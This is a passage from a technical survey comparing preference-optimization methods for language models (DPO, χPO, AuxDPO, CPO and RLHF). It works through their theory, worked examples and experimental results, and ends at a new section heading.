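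and clips the difference between the two terms. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum can multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is on the order of 11.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. The first is a safe answer with a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.5. The next two are rare, each with a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. The fourth response has a reward of 0. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case a wrong guess about which one has the higher reward fits the data as well as the right guess.

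After a wrong guess, with β at 0.1, DPO gives the bad rare response a probability of 60%, while χPO gives it 2.9% and the safe answer 93%. χPO at this β still does better when DPO uses its own best β, about 0.22. DPO then earns 0.08 points less reward than always giving the safe answer, while χPO earns only 0.03 less.

This example avoids the main weaknesses of the earlier counterexamples because every reference probability is positive and every reward is bounded. But it is an equally strong objection to RLHF, which has the same optimum as DPO for the same wrong reward. On this account, replacing DPO with PPO would not solve the problem.

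With enough comparisons, χPO is guaranteed to produce a policy nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the policy class contains the optimum, that implicit rewards are bounded and that the responses come from the reference policy. DPO can fail despite full coverage when the policy class is too small, but the guarantee for χPO does not address that case because it assumes the class contains the optimum.

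Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows average win rates over three runs:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting of one epoch and a β of 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training is too long or β is too small. A stronger penalty should have this effect, which would spare developers some tuning, but the result doesn't show that χPO can beat a well-tuned DPO run. After four epochs, χPO did better with the smaller β, although in theory a weaker penalty should have allowed more over-optimization.

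A simpler fix is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss. The term rewards the policy for keeping probability on responses from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues prove that adding this term isn't enough in general, and that existing guarantees for the method require a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy.

Later work has extended and tested these repairs. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO's theory to private and corrupted preference data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) compares χPO and DPO with a supervised term against PEPO, a new ensemble method. PEPO did better than both on every language model tested, but the gap narrowed when the responses came from the reference policy, as χPO's guarantee requires. Developers who train on public preference datasets usually don't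 meet that condition, because other models wrote the responses. PEPO's own developers ran the comparison, so it needs independent confirmation.

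## Models that cannot represent the optimal policy

A model that cannot represent the optimal policy cannot learn it, even from data that cover every response. DPO's derivation avoids this problem by assuming that the policy can take any form. In an April 2025 talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan pointed out that a real language model can't adjust each response's probability independently of the others. A model is misspecified if no setting of its weights produces the optimal policy.

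Gopalan and colleagues show that a misspecified DPO policy can end up worse than the policy it started from, even with unlimited data and exact optimization. They released the full argument in October 2025 and presented it orally at ICLR 2026.

### DPO as a weighted projection

Every setting of the weights has an implicit reward. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all implicit rewards that the model can produce, and let $r^*$ be the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the member of $\mathcal{R}$ that minimizes

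$$\sum_{y,\,y'} n(y, y')\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y') \,\|\, P_r(y \succ y')\big).$$

Here $n(y, y')$ is the number of times raters compared the two responses, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted share of votes is from the true share. DPO projects the true reward onto the rewards the model can express.

If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise some errors are unavoidable, and DPO puts them on the pairs that raters seldom compared. The final policy then depends on which pairs the data collectors chose, and multiplying all the counts by a thousand would not change that policy.

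### An example with one parameter

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. A positive θ ranks the responses A, C, B, and a negative θ ranks them B, C, A, so no value of θ ranks them in the order of their rewards, B, A, C.

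Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Raters prefer A 73.1% of the time, so DPO fits these comparisons best when A's implicit reward exceeds C's by 1. In this model the difference is βθ, so with β = 10, DPO sets θ to about 0.1. At that value, the model predicts that raters choose B over C only 26.9% of the time, when the true figure is 88.1%. This error adds little to the loss because so few of the comparisons include B.

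RLHF moves θ the other way. Near the starting point, raising θ shifts probability from B to A and leaves C almost unchanged. B is worth 1 more than A, so the expected reward falls by θ/3. The KL penalty is about βθ²/3, which makes the objective approximately

$$2 - \frac{\theta}{3} - \frac{\beta\theta^2}{3}.$$

This is highest at θ = −1/(2β), or −0.05 when β is 10. (Without the approximation, the answer is −0.053.)

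| β = 10 | θ | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.000 |
| DPO, comparisons almost all A against C | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.968 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 2.015 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.050 | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 2.017 |

In the second row, DPO has lowered both the expected reward and the probability of the best response. Poor coverage isn't the cause, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. No policy can therefore give a response more than 3 times its reference probability, which satisfies the global coverage condition that Song and colleagues proposed. DPO makes the policy worse here, whereas in an earlier example from Shi and colleagues it left a restricted policy unchanged.

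RLHF can't lower the expected reward in this way if its reward model is accurate and its optimization exact. The reference policy is always an option, and its KL penalty is zero. Any policy that RLHF chooses instead must therefore increase the expected reward by at least as much as its own KL penalty.

RLHF does better in the example because its reward model can represent something that the policy can't. If the reward model had the same restriction as the policy, so that it could only raise A and lower B by equal amounts, it would learn rewards of 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C from the same comparisons. RLHF would then also choose θ = 0.1, which agrees with Swamy and colleagues' equivalence proof.

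### How far the example reaches

Gopalan and colleagues constructed the example by hand, and it needs an unusual dataset. DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction only when comparisons between A and C make up more than about 65% of the total, assuming the other two pairs are equally common. The paper's setup samples both responses from the reference policy, which is uniform here. All three pairs would then be equally common, and DPO would improve the policy, as in the third row of the table.

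This happens because the logistic loss behaves like a squared error when differences in reward are small, and the least-squares projection gives the same small step as RLHF when both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. In the example, least squares with equal counts gives exactly −0.05, while the logistic loss gives −0.043. The danger is greatest when other models wrote the responses or developers filtered the dataset heavily, as is the case for many public datasets.

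The paper's simulations, whose results match β = 1, confirm how much the mix of comparisons matters. With 50 comparisons of A and C and five of each other pair, DPO cut the probability of B to 0.21 and the expected reward to about 1.90. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the probability to 0.48 and the expected reward to 2.17. IPO also moved in the wrong direction on the lopsided data, though less far than DPO, ending at θ = 0.10.

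The general analysis is also local. It replaces the model's implicit rewards and the RLHF objective with simple approximations around the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a large enough β makes these approximations as accurate as desired. Developers often use a β of around 0.1, which lets the policy move far from the reference.

The counterexample doesn't depend on a large β, because the differences in implicit reward are exactly proportional to θ, and any positive θ brings the expected reward below 2. At β = 0.1, with almost all comparisons between A and C, DPO would nearly always answer A, for an expected reward just under 2. RLHF would nearly always answer B, for an expected reward of almost 3. But adding a second parameter would remove the problem, because the model could then represent any reward for three responses.

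### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, lets the loss explain some preferences without changing the policy. It adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response during training. The loss for a comparison becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big),$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. After training, the developer discards the offsets and keeps the policy.

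Unrestricted offsets could account for every preference and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that, if added to the true reward, would leave the policy RLHF produces unchanged to a first approximation. Formally, the average of $\delta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over responses from the reference policy must be zero.

In the example, θ trades A against B, so the constraint requires A and B to have the same offset. If that offset is 1.5, C has no offset, and βθ is −0.5, the combined rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. These differ from the true rewards only by a constant, so they fit all three kinds of comparison perfectly. Because there are no errors, the number of comparisons of each kind no longer affects the result. At β = 10, θ is −0.05, as in RLHF.

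AuxDPO's guarantee holds only for sufficiently large β. In the lopsided simulation at β = 1, it ended at θ = −0.50 and raised the expected reward to 2.20. The exact RLHF optimum at that β is close to θ = −1.0, with an expected reward of 2.42. AuxDPO moved θ only about halfway to that optimum because its target is the approximate solution.

### Tests on language models

Gopalan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B and tested them on two benchmarks. RewardBench v2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and dispreferred responses, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. To turn MMLU-Pro into preference data, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one. In the in-domain tests, they trained the models on 80% of a benchmark and tested them on the rest. In the transfer tests, they trained the models on UltraFeedback instead.

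The table gives the percentage change from the starting model in how often the policy scored the preferred response higher:

| Model and benchmark | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain | DPO, transfer | AuxDPO, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench v2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
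| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench v2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench v2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. It also beat IPO in nearly all of them, but IPO did slightly better (14.6) in the transfer test of Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro.

Llama 3.1 8B was also tested on MMLU-Pro by having it write out its answers. The starting model got 25.4% right. After training on UltraFeedback, the score was 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. With in-domain training, the score was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

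These are large gains, but they don't establish that misspecification was the problem. The offsets might help for another reason, for instance by letting the policy ignore part of a noisy or idiosyncratic label. Training with offsets but without the constraint would help separate the two explanations.

An experiment on model capacity bears on the theory more directly. If AuxDPO works by correcting misspecification, it should help most when the model has few adjustable parameters. Gopalan and colleagues trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the transformer's layers. For the in-domain tests, they also trained only the last layer, or only small LoRA adapters within it. Over 20 random seeds, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the two most restricted settings, as the theory predicts. Its advantage was also larger in transfer than in-domain, which a theory about fitting the training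 preferences doesn't directly explain.

AuxDPO uses much more memory than DPO. On six of the eight GPUs used for the 8-billion-parameter model, memory use rose from 29.4 GiB to 82.4 GiB.

### How misspecified are large models?

In one sense, every language model is misspecified, because no network has a separate weight for every possible response. But DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, and a large model may have more than enough weights to fit those.

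AuxDPO's constraint can be used to check whether DPO is misspecified on its own training data. The version of UltraFeedback that Gopalan and colleagues describe has about 340,000 comparisons and therefore about 680,000 offsets. Each offset multiplies a gradient vector, and the constraint requires the results to sum to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 8.03 billion entries, one for each weight in the model. Unless the 680,000 vectors are linearly dependent, the only solution is to set every offset to zero. In that case, small changes to the weights can already give the training responses any pattern of implicit rewards, so DPO would have no misspecification on those data.

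To work around this in their implementation, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint only approximately for large models, one batch at a time, and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero, which they call the "trivial solution." The algorithm that produced the results above therefore differs noticeably from the one in the proof. The penalty also averages over responses in the dataset, whereas the theory requires responses from the reference policy.

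Misspecification can still matter. A LoRA run with a few thousand adjustable weights could easily be too restricted for its data. A full model that could fit every comparison in principle may not do so in a single epoch at a low learning rate, and because its responses share weights, training on the ones in the data also changes the probabilities of unseen ones. But when a large model is fully fine-tuned, it seems unlikely that DPO often has to sacrifice one training comparison to fit another, as it does in the three-response example.

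### Does equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang and colleagues also expect large networks to have only a small gap in what they can represent. Their ICML 2026 theorem says that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if RLHF's optimal policy ranks every preferred response higher, which requires

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x, y_w) - r^*(x, y_l)}{\beta}.$$

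The condition fails when the reference policy favours the dispreferred response too strongly for the reward to overcome.

The theorem conflicts with a proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that the two methods share an optimum whenever a finite best-fitting reward exists. That proof places no such condition on the reference policy. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whichever response the optimal policy makes more likely.

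The conflict comes from assuming that the preferred response wins every comparison. To prove that their condition is necessary, Yang and colleagues start from RLHF's optimal policy, make the preferred response slightly more likely, and find that the DPO loss falls under this assumption. But they also assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which some raters choose the other response, and the same change raises the loss on those comparisons.

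For a reward difference of 1, raising the implicit reward gap from 1 to 1.5 lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.201 if the preferred response always wins. If it wins 73.1% of the time, as Bradley-Terry implies, the same change raises the loss from 0.582 to 0.605.

The calculation also proves more than it should, because it never uses the assumption that the condition fails. With unanimous labels, it would show that DPO departs from RLHF's optimum even on pairs that the reference policy ranks correctly. The other half of the proof, that the methods agree when the condition holds, relies on labels that follow Bradley-Terry. Under either assumption about the labels, the reference policy's ranking does not affect whether the optima match.

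The comparison also gives the two methods different information, since RLHF receives the true reward while DPO receives unanimous labels. So the difference actually comes from the problem of deterministic preferences that led to IPO. This problem doesn't depend on the reference policy, and it also affects RLHF when RLHF learns its reward from such labels.

### When the shared optimum ranks a pair wrongly

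Yang and colleagues' condition identifies pairs on which the shared optimum still favours the dispreferred response, and there may be many such pairs. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, with β = 0.1 and a version of UltraFeedback, they report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition.

That figure needs careful interpretation. The average measured reward difference is only 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, this would mean that raters split 50.5% to 49.5%, but the scores are probably not on that scale. The log-ratio of the reference policy's probabilities has a standard deviation of 46.7, and much of this spread may come from differences in response length. A good answer that is 50 tokens longer than a bad one will often be less probable as a whole, even if the model would rarely write the bad one.

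The optimization problem they describe is more convincing. If the reference policy favours the dispreferred response by 46.7 in log-probability and β is 0.1, the implicit reward gap has to reach 4.67 before the policy gives the two responses equal probability. By then the factor that scales DPO's update has fallen from 0.5 to less than 0.01, so training on that pair has almost stopped.

Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that directly rewards ranking the preferred response higher. The resulting loss is DPO's with an extra margin that the implicit reward gap must exceed:

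$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This formula gives extremely large values for whole responses. A response with a reference probability of $e^{-100}$ would contribute $\gamma e^{100}$ to the margin. Yang and colleagues used a γ of 0.25, so their code presumably rescales the probabilities. Their bound on the approximation error also requires γ to be smaller than β times the smallest reference probability, which isn't realistic for text.

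CPO nevertheless did well on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, was 32.6%, compared with 28.9%. A simpler repair treats the reference policy as neutral whenever it favours the dispreferred response. In a separate evaluation with a newer judge, this repair reached 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, while CPO reached 34.0%. Most of CPO's advantage over the simpler repair must therefore come from something other than correcting the reference policy's wrong rankings.

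In their most direct test, Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on the dispreferred responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran DPO or CPO on the rest. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that a bad reference policy harms DPO and harms CPO less. But the results aren't evidence that DPO and RLHF have different optima, because the experiment didn't include PPO, and the KL penalty in RLHF would have kept its policy close to the same bad reference.

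## Finite data when the reward is simpler than the policy

A model that can represent the optimal policy still has to learn it from a limited number of comparisons. Two methods can converge on the same answer as the data grow but need different amounts of data to get close. For example, if heights in a population follow a bell curve, the mean and the median of a sample both converge on the average height, but the median of 157 people is only about as accurate as the mean of 100.

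The difference can be much larger when one method uses a fact that the other doesn't. Suppose house prices depend on only 10 of the 1,000 features in a database. Ordinary regression has to estimate 1,000 coefficients, so it needs data on well over 1,000 sales. A method that selects a short list of relevant features may need only a few hundred. With unlimited data, both would recover the same formula.

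Some researchers think RLHF has an advantage over DPO when data is finite. If recognizing a good response is easier than writing one, a reward model may need fewer comparisons than a policy does.

### When one of the models is too restricted

Shi and colleagues start with unlimited data, where only the limits of the models matter. They judge each policy by the RLHF objective with the true reward:

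| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Which method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well |
| No | No | They tie if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either may win |

RLHF can outperform DPO in an example with three responses. A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has the same single parameter θ as in Gopalan and colleagues' example, so raising A relative to C lowers B relative to C. Raters like A and B equally, so the two effects cancel, and DPO leaves θ at 0, the reference policy, for every β. The expected reward is 0.667. With β at 0.1, RLHF moves θ to about 10 or −10, so the policy almost always gives A or almost always gives B, for an expected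 reward of nearly 1. RLHF has this advantage only when β is below one third, and above that it also returns the reference policy.

Restricting the reward model instead reverses the result. If C's score must lie halfway between A's and B's, the best fit gives all three the same score, and RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the true optimum, which at β = 0.1 almost never produces C.

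Online DPO, which collects preferences on fresh responses from the current policy, doesn't always help a restricted policy. Shi and colleagues prove that it can stay at θ = 0 even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates resemble RLHF's. But they also give a case where the reward model and the policy have the same restriction and online DPO beats both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

The examples that restrict the two models differently are more contrived. In one, RLHF beats DPO by 0.729 to 0.667 because the only available reward model wrongly scores A above B, which happens to break the tie. In another, giving RLHF a larger class of reward models makes it worse than DPO, but the difference in the objective is less than 0.00001.

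Shi and colleagues also tested the middle rows of the table on GPT-2-large, using another model's scores as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF outperformed online DPO. When they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, DPO did better. The results match the theory, though they come from a small model and three random seeds.

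Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment experiment has been cited as further evidence that a weak reward model can make PPO lose to DPO, but DPO also beat PPO in that experiment when PPO used the true reward.

### Why the policy may have more to learn

A language model writes one token at a time, so its policy must account for what is likely to follow each token. Suppose a response has two words, and its reward is 1 if the second word is good and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses a good second word 50% of the time after opening with A and 10% of the time after opening with B. With β at 1, the optimal policy's odds of opening with A rather than B are 1.59 times the reference policy's, even though the reward doesn't depend on the opening word.

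The reward model only needs to learn which second words are good. The policy also needs an adjustment for every opening word, which depends on how the reference policy tends to continue after each one. RLHF has to learn these adjustments too, but it can use its own samples, which the reward model scores without further human labels, while DPO has to infer them from the human comparisons.

Shi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about two-token responses. The symbols are:

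- $n$ is the number of comparisons.
- $d$ is the number of features that describe each token in its context.
- $k$ is the number of those features that affect the first token's part of the reward.

They measure error by taking the difference in reward between the two responses in each comparison, squaring the mistake in the estimated difference, and averaging over the dataset. The table gives the bounds and their values for $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, with every hidden constant set to 1:

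| Estimator | Bound on error | $n$ = 10,000 | $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that uses the best set of $k$ features | $k \log d / n$ | 0.0069 | 0.000069 |
| Reward model with a penalty on the size of its weights | $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ | 0.083 | 0.0083 |
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.1 | 0.001 |

These are upper limits. For DPO, Shi and colleagues also prove a lower limit proportional to $d/n$, which holds for any way of fitting the policy once $n$ is at least about $d^2$, or a million here. Ignoring the unknown constants, the best reward model has about 14 times less error than DPO at that size, but the true ratio could be quite different.

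The result is less favourable to RLHF than it first appears. Finding the best 10 of 1,000 features by brute force is impractical because it means checking about $10^{23}$ sets. The weight penalty is practical, but at a million comparisons its guarantee is worse than DPO's. Ignoring constants, that guarantee is better than $d/n$ only below about 14,000 comparisons, where the lower limit for DPO is unproven. The penalized reward model may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats DPO.

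The advantage also shrinks if the reward depends on more features. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. Llama 3.1 8B's final layer has 4,096 features. If 5% of them are relevant, the ratio of DPO's bound to the best reward model's bound falls to about 2.4.

A similar separation result covers the quality of the final policy, but only for a narrow range of dataset sizes. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the bounds guarantee an advantage for RLHF only between about 1 million and 14 million comparisons, again ignoring constants.

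A more basic problem is that developers usually train reward models by ordinary logistic regression, without limiting the number of features. The guarantee for that method is $d/n$, the same as DPO's. The theorem therefore helps explain RLHF's performance only if neural networks tend to learn simple reward functions without such a limit. In a test with 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that a reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward grew as the amount of data decreased. This fits their account but doesn't show that the reward model relied on fewer features.

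### Why reinforcement learning should add nothing

Swamy and colleagues start from the opposite puzzle, which is why online methods usually do better than offline ones in the studies they review. A reward model is trained only on people's comparisons of responses, so it can lose information about their preferences but can't add any. Sampling responses from the policy doesn't add any either. The paper's equivalence proof also gives RLHF no advantage over DPO when the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards.

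One experiment on the gap between offline and online training used Pythia models, the TL;DR summarization data, and the DPO loss for both methods. The offline run learned from the human comparisons. The online run used a reward model trained on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new training pair. Both runs used the same hyperparameters. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online run's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

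This design is useful because differences between PPO and DPO as optimizers can't explain the results. The results therefore concern the source of the training pairs and may not carry over to PPO.

Swamy and colleagues consider five explanations for the gap and find each incomplete:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence that it is incomplete |
|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves | The reward model that labels them learned from the same human comparisons |
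| Offline DPO doesn't stay close enough to the reference policy | Both runs used the same form of regularization, and the gap remained |
| Online training is an easier optimization problem | Both runs used the same optimizer, and nearly tripling the online data barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | With data from only one policy, a round of online training still improved the DPO policy |
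| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, which needs explaining too |

The second explanation is the coverage argument from Song and colleagues. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains the whole gap.

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that summaries are easier to judge than to write. If training tends to find simple functions first, the reward model will be simple, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but correspond to no simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, DPO would reach the same policy as RLHF if its search were restricted to the smaller set. The only convenient way they know to impose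 that restriction is to train a reward model and optimize it.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues found evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They used reward models of different sizes to choose the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one gave no clear improvement.

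They then looked for tasks where the advantage of online training should disappear. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require little planning. A round of online training raised the DPO policy's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

In another experiment, ROUGE-L replaced human preferences. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. A model has to know the reference summary to judge by this measure, and a model that knows it can copy it, so judging is about as hard as writing. Online training didn't improve the score, even though the policy still had room to improve, since another epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

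These tests are well chosen because they could have contradicted the theory, but both results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement by any method. On ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been inaccurate, and no theory predicts that a bad reward model would help much.

Another result fits the theory less well. When all the training responses came from the fine-tuned model and GPT-4o labelled them, online training from that model only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the reward model was in effect relabelling the same kind of responses. But if a simple reward model restricts the search to better policies, online training should have beaten offline DPO here too. The result suggests that some of the original gap arose because the human comparisons covered responses from many other policies. That can't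 be the whole explanation either, because a second round of online training, starting from the DPO policy, brought a further gain.

### Bounds that seem to favour DPO

In an earlier theoretical comparison, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reached partly different conclusions. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and that the policy's log-probabilities are, up to normalization, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. They measure how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy, without counting the KL penalty. With exact optimization, the part of the loss that comes from limited data is proportional to

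$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ for RLHF}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ for DPO}.$$

The constants depend on how well the comparisons cover the features, and the result for DPO requires a sufficiently large dataset. With 1,000 features for each method, β at 0.1 and the constants set to 1, the bounds at 10,000 comparisons are 0.32 for RLHF and 1 for DPO. The bounds are equal at 100,000 comparisons, and at a million they are 0.032 for RLHF and 0.01 for DPO. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better with small datasets and DPO with large ones.

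That conclusion is doubtful when the reward model and the policy use the same features. For the same β, the optimal policy for RLHF's fitted reward is then the same policy that DPO finds, apart from any limits on the size of the weights. The two methods therefore have the same error, so the difference between their bounds must come from the analysis. Shi and colleagues also find no difference in sample complexity in the simple linear case.

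DPO's faster rate also depends on keeping β fixed, so the KL penalty causes a loss of reward that more data can't remove. RLHF can reduce this loss by setting β to zero, but DPO's bound becomes infinite at that value. The best β for DPO is proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and so is the resulting bound. The comparison then depends on whether the reward or the policy needs more features. Nika and colleagues argue that the reward may need far fewer features in tasks with many steps, which agrees with the later papers.

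Their stronger result for DPO concerns rewards that the reward model can't represent. If its best approximation is off by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, RLHF's bound includes an extra 0.1 that remains no matter how many comparisons people provide. DPO's extra term shrinks if β falls as the dataset grows, provided the policy class contains the optimum and certain KL divergences stay bounded. The third row of Shi and colleagues' table covers the same situation, which could arise when a developer saves computation by using a reward model much smaller than the policy.

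### What DPO can guarantee on its own

Wills and colleagues don't compare DPO with RLHF. They ask how far DPO's loss can be from the lowest loss that any predictor of the preferences could reach. Their upper limit is the sum of three terms:

- An approximation error, which falls as the network grows.
- An error from preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which neither a larger network nor more data can remove.
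- An estimation error, which falls with more data but can rise with the size of the network.

They use this to derive a guarantee for contextual preference accuracy, which measures how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other response's is higher under the policy than under the reference policy. The policy can score perfectly even if it lowers both probabilities, so the guarantee is little evidence of the quality of its responses.

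The guarantee can also be very loose. In the earlier example, the preferences rank A, B and C consistently but don't fit Bradley-Terry, because A is chosen over C 80% of the time instead of 88.1%. If the three responses are equally common, the Bradley-Terry term allows DPO's accuracy to fall 8.4 percentage points short of the best possible. DPO would actually lose no accuracy, because the best-fitting scores still rank A above B and B above C.

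The estimation error is also large at realistic sample sizes. Suppose the network's scores lie between −1 and 1 and the dataset has 60,908 comparisons, as in the version of UltraFeedback that Ivison and colleagues used. At 95% confidence, the part of the bound that depends only on sample size allows a loss of 22 percentage points, before counting the network's complexity.

The theorem assumes that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, that the scores that best approximate the preferences vary smoothly with the text, and that training finds the global minimum. It also excludes cases where one response is always preferred to the other, which are the cases that led to IPO.

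Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, avoid the assumption of a global minimum by analysing a short training run. Their results cover DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses the hinge loss familiar from support vector machines. In their model, prompts form two clusters, each response is a single token, and the preferred token depends on the cluster. A random fraction ε of the labels is wrong. If the clusters are far enough apart, the trained model makes very few errors with high probability as long as

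$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, and $C$ is an unknown constant. With $C = 1$ and γ = 1, the method tolerates 25% wrong labels with 1,000 comparisons and 41% with 10,000. If γ is 0.1, there is no guarantee even with 10,000 comparisons and perfect labels.

This helps explain how DPO can learn from a dataset like Anthropic's, where over 25% of the labels are noisy, according to work that Im and Li cite. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as long as most labels are right. But the model is close to ordinary classification with two answers. It doesn't cover long responses, or systematic mistakes such as a preference for length, which more data would reinforce.

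### Experiments that could refute these theories

Swamy and colleagues' theory implies that the advantage of online training should disappear with enough human comparisons, because the data would eventually determine the best policy directly. In their experiments so far, the gap stayed roughly constant as they increased the training data up to the full TL;DR dataset. They suggest that the full dataset is still far too small, which is plausible but makes the prediction hard to test. A fairer test would add comparisons until offline DPO stopped improving. If DPO still performed worse than the online method despite good coverage, a shortage of data couldn't be the reason.

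The theory also predicts a larger advantage for online training on tasks with many steps, such as long conversations or work by software agents, if success is still easy to judge. To test this, researchers would need to measure how hard judging is before comparing the methods, for instance by finding the smallest reward model that reaches a given accuracy. Otherwise, they could explain any result by deciding afterwards that the task had been easy or hard to judge.

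A more direct experiment would test the reward model without the policy's own samples. Researchers could train a reward model on human comparisons, use it to label a large, fixed collection of responses from other models, and run offline DPO on those labels. If the reward's simplicity explains the online advantage, this should recover much of it. If it recovers almost none, the advantage probably comes from training on the policy's own responses.

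According to Shi and colleagues' table, RLHF should eventually fall behind DPO as the reward model shrinks and the policy stays the same size. Swamy and colleagues saw no such decline when they used smaller reward models to select summaries, but those models may not have been small enough, or summaries may be unusually easy to judge. Repeating the test with PPO on mathematics or programming, where a small model often can't tell whether an answer is right, would be more likely to reveal the reward model size at which DPO starts to do better.

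## Training that makes preferred responses less likely

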